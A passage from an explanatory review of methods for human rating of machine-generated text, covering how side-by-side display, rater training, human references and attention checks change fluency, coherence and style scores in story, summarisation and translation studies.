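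Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was. They didn't rate fluency itself, but many definitions of fluency include grammar, coherence or both. Each experiment used new workers, all from English-speaking countries and with good records on Mechanical Turk. Three groups saw only human stories, one group saw only GPT-2 stories, and one group saw the human and GPT-2 stories for a prompt on the same page. Three English teachers also rated all 400 stories.

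| Raters and what they saw | Stories by | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories only (three groups) | People | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories only | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both side by side | People | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 |
| Crowd, both side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | People | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 |
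| Teachers, one kind at a time | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw only human-written or only machine-generated stories gave the two kinds similar coherence scores. The human stories scored higher by 0.29, 0.10 or 0.23, depending on which group rated them. The 0.29 and 0.10 differences come from the same stories, so the gap between them is due to the raters. The 0.29 and 0.23 differences were statistically significant, but a team that had hired only the second group would have found no significant difference.

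The choice of workers could even reverse the result and make GPT-2 seem to write more coherently than people. Workers from countries where English is not the main language gave the human stories an average coherence rating of 3.45, significantly below the 3.82 that the English-speaking group had given GPT-2.

Workers who saw both stories on one page rated the human stories 0.44 higher on coherence and 0.79 higher on relevance. The human stories' coherence score was slightly lower than in any of the three groups that saw them alone, but GPT-2's score fell further. The human stories scored 3.83 for coherence here, almost exactly what GPT-2's stories had scored on their own, so neither score means much without the other scores from the same experiment.

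Some of the workers' trouble came from rushing. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. When the team removed these people from the second group, the coherence score of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33. Putting a second story on the page may make a difference in quality easier to notice at a glance, though it can't make anyone read carefully.

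Seeing both stories did not affect the grammar scores, which were 3.83 for the human-written stories and 3.82 for GPT-2's. GPT-2's sentences were generally grammatical even when the story made no sense, so there was probably little difference in grammar for raters to notice.

### The teachers

The three teachers were all qualified to teach English as a foreign language. They rated the 200 human stories first and the 200 GPT-2 stories a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. They rated the human stories 0.65 higher on coherence and 1.28 higher on relevance. Both gaps were wider than the crowd's, even when the crowd saw the stories side by side. Like the crowd, the teachers found no real difference in grammar.

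The teachers and the crowd gave GPT-2 similar coherence scores, 3.73 and 3.82. The paper's text says the teachers scored it well below the crowd, but the crowd score it cites, 4.11, is the first crowd group's score for the human stories. The two groups differed more on the coherence of the human stories, which the teachers scored 4.38 and the crowd about 4.0. On relevance, the teachers scored GPT-2 much lower than the crowd did, and the human stories only a little higher.

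All three teachers said they had to recalibrate when they reached the GPT-2 stories, because these were so much worse than the human ones, and that it would have been easier to see both kinds together. They took 87 seconds over each GPT-2 story, compared with 70 for each human one, partly because they were trying to work out what the author had meant. By then each teacher had read 200 human stories to compare the GPT-2 stories with, whereas the crowd workers who rated GPT-2's output had read none, at least in this task.

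Karpinska and colleagues repeated the experiment with three certified teachers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. These teachers rated the human stories higher than the machine-generated ones on coherence (4.55 against 3.99) and about the same on grammar (4.28 against 4.25). They too rated the human stories before the machine-generated ones, so neither experiment shows how teachers would rate the two kinds mixed together.

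### Mixing the stories at random

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, followed the same procedure with 200 human stories from the forum and 200 from their own GPT-2 model. Three teachers from Upwork rated the stories in separate blocks, but with the GPT-2 stories first and no break before the human ones. The paper's reviewers asked why the stories were not mixed, so Chiang and Lee recruited three other teachers, who rated all 400 in random order.

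| Criterion | People, separate | GPT-2, separate | Gap | People, mixed | GPT-2, mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.76 | 3.56 | 0.20 | 3.89 | 3.88 | 0.01 |
| Coherence | 4.29 | 3.19 | 1.10 | 4.35 | 3.49 | 0.86 |
| Likability | 3.78 | 2.59 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 2.89 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 3.35 | 2.38 | 0.97 | 3.71 | 2.37 | 1.34 |

The human stories' lead over GPT-2's on grammar disappeared when the stories were mixed. Two of the three new teachers still gave the human stories higher marks for grammar, so the lead must have disappeared because the third preferred GPT-2's grammar by almost enough to cancel out the other two's preference.

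It's hard to say whether mixing caused the change, because the teachers were different too. The order of the stories may have mattered. The first three teachers spent between 6 and 10 hours on the task and rated every GPT-2 story before any human story, so if they became more lenient over time, the human stories would have benefited. Random mixing spreads that effect evenly over both kinds of story. The teachers may also have disagreed about what counts as grammar. One of the first three told Chiang and Lee that punctuation doesn't, and a teacher who thinks it does would be harder on carelessly typed Reddit stories.

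The results for coherence are clearer. All four groups of teachers in these studies, twelve people in total, gave human stories higher average scores than machine stories, by 0.56 to 1.10 points. Mixing human and machine stories did not widen the gap, so putting good and bad writing together does not always exaggerate the difference.

### Why the surrounding texts matter

Karpinska and colleagues suspected that workers who read one incoherent story after another become more generous because they have nothing better to compare the stories with. Similarly, an annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which people scored texts for subjectivity, reported that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. This is a contrast effect, in which a text's score moves away from the scores of the texts around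 it.

Raters also need some examples before they know what the scale means. The teachers in the 2021 study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and those in Chiang and Lee's study said 5 to 10. Most crowd workers rated only one or two stories. A human-written story on the same page gives them at least one comparison.

The most careful measurement of these effects in text rating comes from a machine translation study, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). Professional translators judged Japanese translations of 38 English documents. Each document had ten translations, nine by machines and one by a person. The raters marked errors as minor or major, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The team showed one, two, three or four translations per screen, in random order, to see how the number shown affected the scores.

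They first tested for contrast by comparing a system's scores when the other translations on the screen were strong with its scores when they were weak. Strong alternatives lowered a score by about half a point out of 100 on average, and by 1.4 points in the largest of their six estimates. They also measured the typical gap between two translations' scores.

| Translations per screen | Average gap, same screen | Average gap, different screens | Best system's lead over the worst |
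|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

In every condition, the gaps between scores were narrower for translations on the same screen than for translations on separate screens, so side-by-side display does not seem to have made raters exaggerate differences. The best system's lead over the worst was also smaller when raters saw several translations at once. This is probably because some of the gap between separate screens is noise. A rater who scores two similar translations at different times may be stricter one time than the other.

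Three translations per screen worked best overall. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, compared with 20 when each translation had its own screen. The time per passage also fell from 78 seconds to 54, because raters had to read the source only once.

Half a point out of 100 is equivalent to 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-2's coherence score fell by 0.43, about 20 times as much, when crowd workers saw its stories beside human ones. Part of the fall may not be due to contrast, because different people rated the stories in each experiment, and the three equally qualified groups had differed by up to 0.19 on the same human stories.

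The translation experiment may also understate the effect. Even when each translation had its own screen, the translators eventually saw all the translations of a document and could change earlier scores, so nobody rated a translation in isolation. They also had the source text and a written description of each band of the scale, such as "perfectly natural" for the top one. The crowd workers had only the words "lowest" and "highest", so they had much more room to shift their standards.

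Even a small contrast effect can change the order of systems with close scores. The two best systems in the translation experiment were never more than 0.8 points apart, so either could have ranked higher because its translations were shown beside weaker ones. Zouhar and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the translations for each screen at random. Each system's translations then appear beside strong and weak ones about equally often, and most of the effect cancels out in the averages.

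### Hidden references in machine translation

Translation researchers run the largest regular tests of this kind at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The organisers collect translations from dozens of systems and have people score them. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged output from 60 systems. Where a human translation exists, the organisers can include it among the outputs as if it were another system's, and its rank shows how the machines compare with a person.

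Human-written sentences do not always rank first in such comparisons. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, the human translation ranked third, fourth or fifth out of ten, depending on how many translations were on the screen.

Raters may recognise a human reference even when it isn't labelled. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) shuffled the order of four translations in every document so that raters couldn't identify one by its position. Raters reported that they could still sometimes tell where a translation came from by patterns such as never translating foreign names. A rater who recognises the human version may score it more generously or more harshly, and researchers can't easily tell which.

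In two changes from earlier evaluations, WMT (2026) planned to show raters several translations side by side and encouraged translators to make references by correcting machine output (post-editing) instead of starting from scratch. Many language pairs would have no human reference. For ten such pairs and six others, *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built substitutes from machine output, called pseudo-references. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document, and a program chose one using automatic quality scores.

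The automatic scores sometimes failed to penalize text in the wrong language. A language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 documents chosen with an early version of the program. Most of these were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Nine were false alarms in which the detector confused Indonesian with Malay. The team added a penalty for the wrong language, which removed the problem.

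The finished pseudo-references ranked thirteenth of 44 when people scored them alongside the other systems, so they would not have worked as an upper bound on the systems' scores. They averaged 78.0, while human translations from scratch averaged 83.7 on the same passages and ranked first overall.

Post-edited human translations are harder to rank. Kanojia and colleagues ranked them eighth when averaging over passages and second when averaging over documents. A software document could contain up to 37 passages, while each spoken document counted as one, so the two averages weight the two kinds of text very differently. The team concluded that a single human reference "is not a fixed ceiling".

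### Damaged items and attention checks

Human references are a weak test of whether raters are paying attention, because a careful rater may have good reasons to score one low. A deliberately damaged sentence is a better test. Graham and colleagues repeated two random words in the wrong places in some translations and expected a careful rater to score each damaged copy below its original. This test depends only on the order of the two scores, so it works for both strict and lenient raters, and the researcher doesn't need to know the right score for either sentence.

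Chiang and Lee's second experiment shows roughly how much damage readers notice when programs replace words in news headlines and short summaries with rough synonyms. Three programs made these replacements to fool an automatic news classifier. In one item, "will expand its phone service" became "will further its phone deployment". Three English teachers rated how natural and fluent each text was, using a form that mixed equal numbers of original texts and of each program's versions. The originals averaged 4.55, and the three programs' versions averaged 2.17, 2.16 and 3.01.

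The originals are the human references here, and the teachers rated them between 1.5 and 2.4 points above the altered versions, a far larger gap than any in the story experiments. Contrast with the originals probably explains only part of this gap, because ChatGPT also rated the originals higher, and Chiang and Lee treat each of its ratings as independent of the others. ChatGPT gave the originals 4.32 and the altered versions 2.12, 2.42 and 3.71, so its average gap was about three-quarters as large as the teachers'.

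Damage this obvious can identify raters who click at random, but it is a weak test of whether a rater can judge two competent sentences. Someone can notice "further its phone deployment" and still miss a slightly awkward preposition. Damaged items also lower the overall quality of what raters see, so they may make the other sentences look a little better. This should affect all systems alike if each rater sees the same share of damaged items.

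The rating tool for the 2026 conference has such tests built in. *Pearmut* (2026) describes the tool's attention checks as ordinary items with a rule for which answers pass. Tutorials work the same way but also warn raters when they answer incorrectly. This lets researchers check raters on errors like those in real translations, not just on scrambled words. The 2026 data contain 102,060 scored items, not counting tutorials and attention checks.

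### When a reference misleads

Some references are badly written. One of the human stories in Chiang and Lee's study contains "I so small flakes of snow", with "so" in place of "saw". A teacher who discussed the story gave its grammar a 2 or a 3. Such stories are fine as a sample of what people post on Reddit, but they set a low upper bound for a system that is supposed to write well.

Old texts cause a different problem. Gero and colleagues' references included sentences from gothic novels, such as "a little while, and all this will appear a dream." A literary scholar will recognise this as good writing of its period, but a rater who asks whether a native speaker would say it today may well give it a lower fluency score. A system that modernised the sentence could then score higher on fluency than the reference despite failing to write in the gothic style.

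A human reference that scores below some of the systems is still useful as a point of comparison, but not as an upper bound. For example, the teachers' grammar scores were 4.56 for GPT-2 and 4.50 for the reference, and it would be misleading to report that GPT-2 reached 101% of human quality. Current models are likely to outscore the reference often, so researchers would do better to report the difference between the two scores together with its uncertainty.

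In the story experiments, the crowd's gaps on coherence and relevance were still smaller than the teachers' when the crowd saw both stories, which gives little reason to share critics' worry that side-by-side display exaggerates differences. A better objection is that most readers never see two versions of a text. If a leaflet's phrasing seems clumsy only next to a better version, the clumsiness may not matter to a patient who reads just one. Side-by-side ratings are good for finding out which system writes better. Separate ratings may be closer to what a reader would notice, although they are noisier and need more raters.

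In style transfer, the human reference is often the source sentence itself, as it was for Gero and colleagues. Seeing the source next to the rewrite draws the rater's attention to the words the system changed, so the rater may end up marking the edits instead of the sentence. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, a translation lost only about 0.2 points out of 100 when the others on the screen resembled it more closely. But those were competing translations, not an original and its edited versions.

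Researchers can give raters human-written references without revealing what the system changed by choosing sentences other than the one it rewrote. For example, a rater who scores a rewritten gothic sentence can compare it with a different gothic sentence, which shows what good prose in that style sounds like. If the study also asks about meaning, raters can see the source after they score fluency. Chiang and Lee used separate forms for the two questions. The fluency form showed one news text at a time, and the meaning form showed the original and altered versions together, with the changed words in bold.

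## Comparisons of trained and untrained readers

Researchers who can afford only a few raters have to decide whether to pay for trained ones. People who favour experts usually believe that experts agree more with each other, notice different things, or are more often right. One of these beliefs can be true when another is false. For example, three copy editors who learned never to split an infinitive will all mark down "She wants to really understand it". They agree with each other and notice something most readers miss, but they are wrong about fluency, because native speakers say such sentences every day.

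### Fifty authors and their imitators

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025, last revised November 2026) gave the same texts to 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and to 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific.

The 28 writers first wrote the human passages for the comparison. Each received 20 excerpts by a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Haruki Murakami, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the content. They then wrote a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style, for $75 and with no time limit. The writers imitated each of 50 authors three times, producing 150 passages.

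Chakrabarty and colleagues produced some of the AI passages by prompting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same material the writers received. They produced the others with copies of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the complete works of one of 30 living authors.

Readers then saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. For writing quality, they chose the better written passage. For style fidelity, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better matched its style and voice. Three trained readers judged each pair, along with 19 general readers for the prompted AI passages and 21 for the fine-tuned ones.

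| AI version and question | Trained readers, odds ratio | Trained readers chose AI | General readers, odds ratio | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style fidelity | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios are easy to misread because each one divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds. The odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. If the AI passage wins 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.85, and the human passage's are 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.35, which gives an odds ratio of about 8. Since the two odds are reciprocals, the odds ratio is the square of the AI passage's odds. The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, so an odds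 ratio of 8.16 means that the AI passage won 2.86 times for every human win, or 74% of the time. A reader who took 8.16 to mean eight wins for every loss would think that it had won 89% of the time.

With prompted models, trained readers chose the human passage more than 70% of the time on both questions, while general readers split evenly on style and slightly preferred the AI's writing. With fine-tuned models, both groups preferred the AI passage, and general readers did so by a wider margin.

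The percentages also imply a rough minimum for agreement within each group. Two readers who each choose the AI passage 80% of the time will pick the same passage about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), even if nothing about the particular pair sways them. For style, the minimum with prompted passages is 59% for trained readers and 50% for general readers. With fine-tuned passages, it is 62% for trained readers and 68% for general readers. A group with a strong shared preference will therefore show high agreement whether or not its readers are trained.

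Two features of the design make the gap between the groups harder to interpret. The trained readers had written the human passages themselves. None judged their own work, but they knew the assignment and may have recognised and favoured a fellow student's approach to it. That can't explain why they later chose the fine-tuned AI, but it could partly explain why they chose AI less often than the general readers did. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models also produced only one passage, which the team paired with all three human imitations of that author, so an unusually good or bad passage counted three times.

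The general readers may not always have read closely. The team excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two 450-word passages take most people over three minutes to read. Readers also had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which probably caught more of the careless ones.

### What carries over to fluency scores

These readers chose which passage was "better written overall" and did not score sentences for fluency. That is a much broader question than whether a sentence is well-formed and natural. Most of the sentences the models wrote in 2024 were probably grammatical, so the trained readers must have objected to something other than grammar.

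In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said that trained readers disliked over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness, while general readers gave more weight to clarity and flow. A rater using a 1-to-5 fluency scale should not take off marks for a stock metaphor, and smoothness is close to what the scale is meant to reward. The general readers' votes on quality are therefore probably closer to fluency ratings than the trained readers' votes are, and the two groups might well differ less on a plain fluency question than they did on quality.

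The length of the text also matters, because some of what trained readers object to hardly shows in single sentences. A reader may forgive one cliché in a sentence but lose patience with the sixth in a passage.

The style question applies better to style transfer. Both passages in a pair followed the same outline, and readers could see the original, so they couldn't answer from subject matter, as the literary scholars in the 2019 study could. A style transfer study could use the same design with sentences instead of passages.

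The specific percentages are already dated, since GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old. Trained readers might now rate a model more favorably even if it was only prompted. Fine-tuning a 2024 model was enough to change their judgments.

### Do trained readers agree more with each other?

The closest evidence on fluency comes from summaries of news articles. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected scores from 1 to 5 for 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five Mechanical Turk workers followed the same instructions to score every summary for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Fluency meant the quality of individual sentences, which should have no formatting problems or obvious grammatical errors. The experts had all written about automatic summarisation, two in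 academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis, so they knew the task well but were not specialists in language.

In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with an alpha over all four criteria of 0.41 against 0.49. Only the experts had a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and reviewed the summaries where any two of them differed by more than two points. Their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise must reflect corrected slips, but people who revise outlying scores while seeing their colleagues' scores will agree more whether or not the new scores are better.

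*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models judge text, reports an alpha for fluency alone of 0.59 for the experts in the released data and about 0.5 for the crowd. The experts' lead is small, and a second round of ratings by the crowd might have removed it.

A much smaller test points more strongly in the same direction. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) describes a system that translates English into Kokborok, a language of northeast India, and a test in which three people scored 50 translations for fluency from 1 to 5. It reports a kappa of 0.67 between a linguist and a researcher who speaks the language natively, and 0.13 for a native speaker without training. Because only one rater was untrained, the low kappa could reflect either the lack of training or that person's unusual taste.

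Students can also agree with professionals about as well as they agree with each other. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025), both groups scored translated paragraphs of literature from 0 to 6 for overall quality, especially style. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two people rank the same items and is 1 when the rankings match. On the same paragraphs, students reached 0.35 with other students and 0.36 with professional translators. If training gave professionals a shared standard that students lacked, the students should have agreed more with each other than with the professionals.

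The evidence that experts agree more about fluency than untrained readers do is therefore weak, and most of it comes from experts who conferred with each other. On style, the trained readers in the study of fifty authors had stronger preferences than the general readers when the passages came from prompted models, but the general readers had stronger preferences when the models were fine-tuned.

### Do trained readers notice different things?

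Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, correlated the experts' average fluency score for each SummEval summary with the crowd workers' average and found a correlation of 0.05, which is close to zero. One crowd worker's fluency scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd workers were not rating at random.

Differences between the 16 systems explained 24% of the variation in the experts' fluency scores but only 1% of the variation in the crowd's, about as much as chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on which news article was being summarized. Ranking the systems by the crowd's fluency scores would have produced only noise, even though those scores would have passed every standard check of rater agreement.

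Fabbri and colleagues print some of the summaries with both sets of scores. Three of these summaries describe a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover.

| Summary | Experts' fluency score | Crowd's fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Well written throughout | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Muddled pronouns and facts, but sound sentences | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Repeats itself and says the fall was "caught on camera camera camera" | 1.7 | 2.8 |

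The experts distinguished fluency from the other criteria and used most of the scale. They gave the muddled summary 4.7 for fluency but only 2.0 for factual consistency. The crowd workers gave it 3.4 for both, which suggests that they formed one general impression and based each score on it.

General impressions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 even between the crowd's overall scores and the experts' overall scores. Workers would also agree with each other but with nobody else if their scores had been matched to the wrong summaries. Narayanan leaves the cause open and points out that the ratings don't prove either group right. Still, a 2.8 for "camera camera camera" is hard to defend when a faultless summary gets 3.4.

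The choice of panel also affects how well a language model appears to judge fluency. One model's fluency scores for these summaries correlated at 0.43 with the experts' scores and at 0.03 with the crowd's.

Untrained readers often look at features of fluency. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. Half the workers saw human texts mixed with texts by GPT-2, and half saw human texts mixed with texts by GPT-3, a much stronger model. Workers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50%, the same as guessing, with GPT-3. In a sample of 150 of the explanations that workers in the GPT-3 group had to give for their answers, 47% of the comments concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and 25% concerned content.

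Workers drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a careless person and others as a sign of a bad machine, and their agreement (alpha) was close to zero. Attention to grammar no longer helps raters tell who wrote a text, because GPT-3's grammar was already good, but it is still useful for judging fluency. Workers who check a story's spelling and ignore its plot judge the story poorly, but they do at least part of a fluency rater's job.

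Clark and colleagues gave new groups of workers three practice texts with the answers explained. Comments on form then fell to 33% and comments on content rose to 50%, but accuracy rose only to 55%. A few minutes of training seems to redirect people's attention much more easily than it improves their judgement. A fluency study could use similar practice to direct raters to form instead of content, with sentences that have sound grammar and absurd content, or the other way round.

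### Are trained readers more often right?

This claim is the hardest to test because a researcher needs some way of knowing the right answer. For fluency, the closest thing to a right answer comes from linguistics.

Linguists build theories of grammar on judgements about which sentences are possible, and for decades they mostly relied on their own. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) checked a random sample of the judgements published in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, between 2001 and 2010. The sample covered 148 contrasts, each with eight pairs of sentences, according to Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*. In one contrast, "It seems to him that Kim solved the problem" is good and "He seems to that Kim solved the problem" is bad. In another,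 "Ginny remembered to bring the beer" is good and "Ginny remembered to have bought the beer" is doubtful.

Altogether, 936 ordinary English speakers recruited online judged the sentences. Some scored them from 1 to 7, some relative to a reference sentence that had a fixed score, and some picked the better of two. They agreed with the linguists on about 95% of the contrasts, or all but seven or eight.

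This result is reassuring for fluency studies that use untrained native speakers, because they can tell when a sentence is clearly broken. The English teachers in the 2021 story experiments also agreed with crowd workers about grammar.

The 95% figure covers only which sentence in a matched pair is worse, and two people can agree about that while one scores the better sentence 3 and the other scores it 5. When other linguists collected ratings for single sentences from the same journal, they found that experts and ordinary speakers mostly agreed but differed in many cases. The contrasts in the matched pairs are also much starker than most differences between sentences that a current system writes. In addition, the participants judged acceptability, which is related to grammar but not identical to it. "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" breaks no rule that linguists agree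 on, yet hardly anyone can follow it. Fluency raters should give it a low score, but a linguist who works out the structure may be the rater most tempted to score it higher.

#### Translation

Translation researchers have argued longest about who should do the rating. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) report in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* that the teams in the field's 2006 annual evaluation rated each other's output for adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. Later the organisers often used crowd workers for translations into English, because a rater who compares a translation with an English reference doesn't need to know the source language.

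Between 2017 and 2018, three groups of researchers reported that crowd workers missed subtle errors or that professional translators were better at telling human translations from machine ones. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-mark the annual evaluation's translations. According to Narayanan, the professionals' ranking of systems differed substantially from the crowd's. The evaluation's organisers have prioritised professionals since about 2022.

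Haq and colleagues ran a new crowd test on German-to-English translations, and the workers ranked the human translation last. They were scoring how well each translation matched the meaning of another human translation. This method favors literal machine translations over freely phrased human ones, so the result is weak evidence about whether crowd workers can recognize fluent English.

The latest comparison, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026), includes a separate fluency score. It covers English-to-Russian translations by seven leading 2024 systems and one human translator, and compares their marks from the original evaluation with new marks from two groups. One group was in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but were not required to have a translation degree or translation experience. The other was thirteen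 professional translators, who had both.

| Raters | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage | Human translation's rank among eight, overall score | Its rank by weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3rd | 1st |
| In-house evaluators | 2 min 28 s | 3.34 | 3rd | 4th |
| Professional translators | 6 min 19 s | 4.66 | 1st | 3rd |

Only the professionals gave the human translation the highest overall score, and its lead over the best system was 0.07 points out of 100, effectively a tie. Their overall score was the average of separate marks for accuracy and fluency. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken the human translator on accuracy but still trail on fluency, a difference that a single overall mark hides.

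The groups differed in more than training. The professionals used a new marking scheme and took eleven times as long as the original annotators. The in-house evaluators used the same scheme as the original annotators, took four times as long and marked five times as many errors, so most of that improvement could have come from the extra time. They also marked nearly as many major errors as the professionals did, 1.68 per passage against 1.74. The extra errors the professionals marked were mostly minor. A reasonable guess is that, when all raters take their time, expertise helps them notice small awkwardnesses rather than blunders, and small awkwardnesses are most of what is left in current output.

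Zhang and colleagues found a wider gap in literary translation. They counted how often raters preferred published human translations to those of the top machine systems, which were GPT-4o, Google Translate, and DeepL or Qwen. Students judged the translations twice, once by scoring them from 0 to 6 and once by picking the best and worst of a small set.

| Direction | Students, 0–6 score | Students, best and worst | Professionals, 0–6 score |
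|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| English to German | 60% | 87% | 83% |
| German to Chinese | 25% | 95% | not tested |
| English to Chinese | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| Average | 42.5% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

Professionals preferred the human translation about twice as often as students using the same scale. The averages overstate the gap slightly, because no professional rated translations from German to Chinese. Across the other three directions, the students' average was 48%.

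The students also had a harder job. They scored every system's output, including some very poor translations, so the good ones had to get similar scores near the top of the scale, and a tie counted as a failure to prefer the human version. The professionals scored only the best few translations and could spread out their scores. They rated the human translation 1.8 points above GPT-4o's, while the students rated it 0.4 points above. When the students picked the best and worst of four or five translations, which rules out ties for first place, they preferred the human version almost as often as the professionals did, and slightly more often in English to German.

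The argument is also circular, because Zhang and colleagues count a rater as right for preferring the human translation, on the assumption that experienced literary translators translate better than machines. That is sensible for published literature and the systems of 2024, but it can't be tested with the same ratings, and the professional translators in the 2026 experiment on Japanese ranked the human version third to fifth out of ten. Here, too, the raters judged overall and artistic quality, of which fluency is only a part.

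#### Style

Researchers can check judgments of style, unlike judgments of fluency, by using real texts whose source they know. *On the interaction of automatic evaluation and task framing* (De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues, 2020) reports a test with headlines from two Italian newspapers, the left-wing *la Repubblica* and the right-wing *Il Giornale*. Three judges had to say which paper each headline came from. They were right between 57% and 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.16. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of headlines scored about 80%.

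The judges' alpha of 0.16, though low, is higher than their accuracy can explain. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them will agree on 52% of the headlines, for an alpha of about 0.04. An alpha of 0.16 means that the judges agreed on about 58%. They must have shared some idea of what each paper sounds like, and it was often wrong, so agreement among raters, trained or not, can come from a shared stereotype.

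De Mattei and colleagues don't describe the judges' training, so their test compares people with a machine rather than experts with lay readers. In the 2019 study, literary scholars sorted sentences by genre but untrained readers did not, so that test offers no comparison either. In the study of fifty authors, trained and untrained readers answered the same style question, but it has no right answer because neither passage was by the author.

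Trained readers may well be better judges of style, but these studies can't show it. For fluency, training seems to help readers little in judging plain grammatical errors. It may help somewhat with minor awkwardness, though the best evidence for that comes from professionals who also had far more time.

### The case for untrained readers

Most texts are written for people without a degree in creative writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, so a publisher trying to predict sales would do better to ask them than the study's 28 writers. In a *New York Times* quiz that they cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages, close to the 57% of general readers who preferred prompted AI writing in the study. A sentence that ordinary readers find natural is fluent for its audience, even if a literary scholar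 finds it bland.

Untrained readers are also cheaper. The trained readers received $75 for every ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes six minutes, five general readers cost as much as one trained reader. For a single text, three raters can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so one person's taste can decide the winner, whereas 19 or 21 raters give a usable percentage.

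Adding raters doesn't correct a bias they share. Fifty crowd workers like the five in SummEval would have produced steadier averages, but those averages still wouldn't have shown differences between the systems. Before the main study, researchers can guard against this at little cost by having two or three trained raters and the crowd workers score the same small sample. If the two groups' scores are unrelated, the task or the raters need to change.

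Screening also reduces the savings. Clark and colleagues rejected about 19% of their participants, mostly for explanations that were copied, vague or irrelevant. In the text-only version of Haq and colleagues' test, 42 of 225 workers passed the quality check, and the team could use only a fifth of the ratings it collected. If a team pays everyone and can use only a fifth of the ratings, each usable rating costs five times the advertised price, which cancels roughly all of the savings in the example above.

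Changing the task may be a better use of the money, since the translation students came close to the professionals just by picking the best and worst instead of giving scores. A team that can't afford literary scholars can still give ordinary readers a few sentences to compare, tell them clearly what to ignore, and give them enough time to read.

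## Why fluency scores can favour outputs close to the source

Better scales, raters and comparison sentences help people judge a sentence's fluency, but they don't show how much the system changed the source, because fluency questions don't cover the source. This is rarely a problem in English-to-German translation, since an English sentence returned unchanged is obviously not German. In style transfer, the source and the output are in the same language, so a system that returns the source unchanged can get a high fluency score.

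### How a copy earns its score

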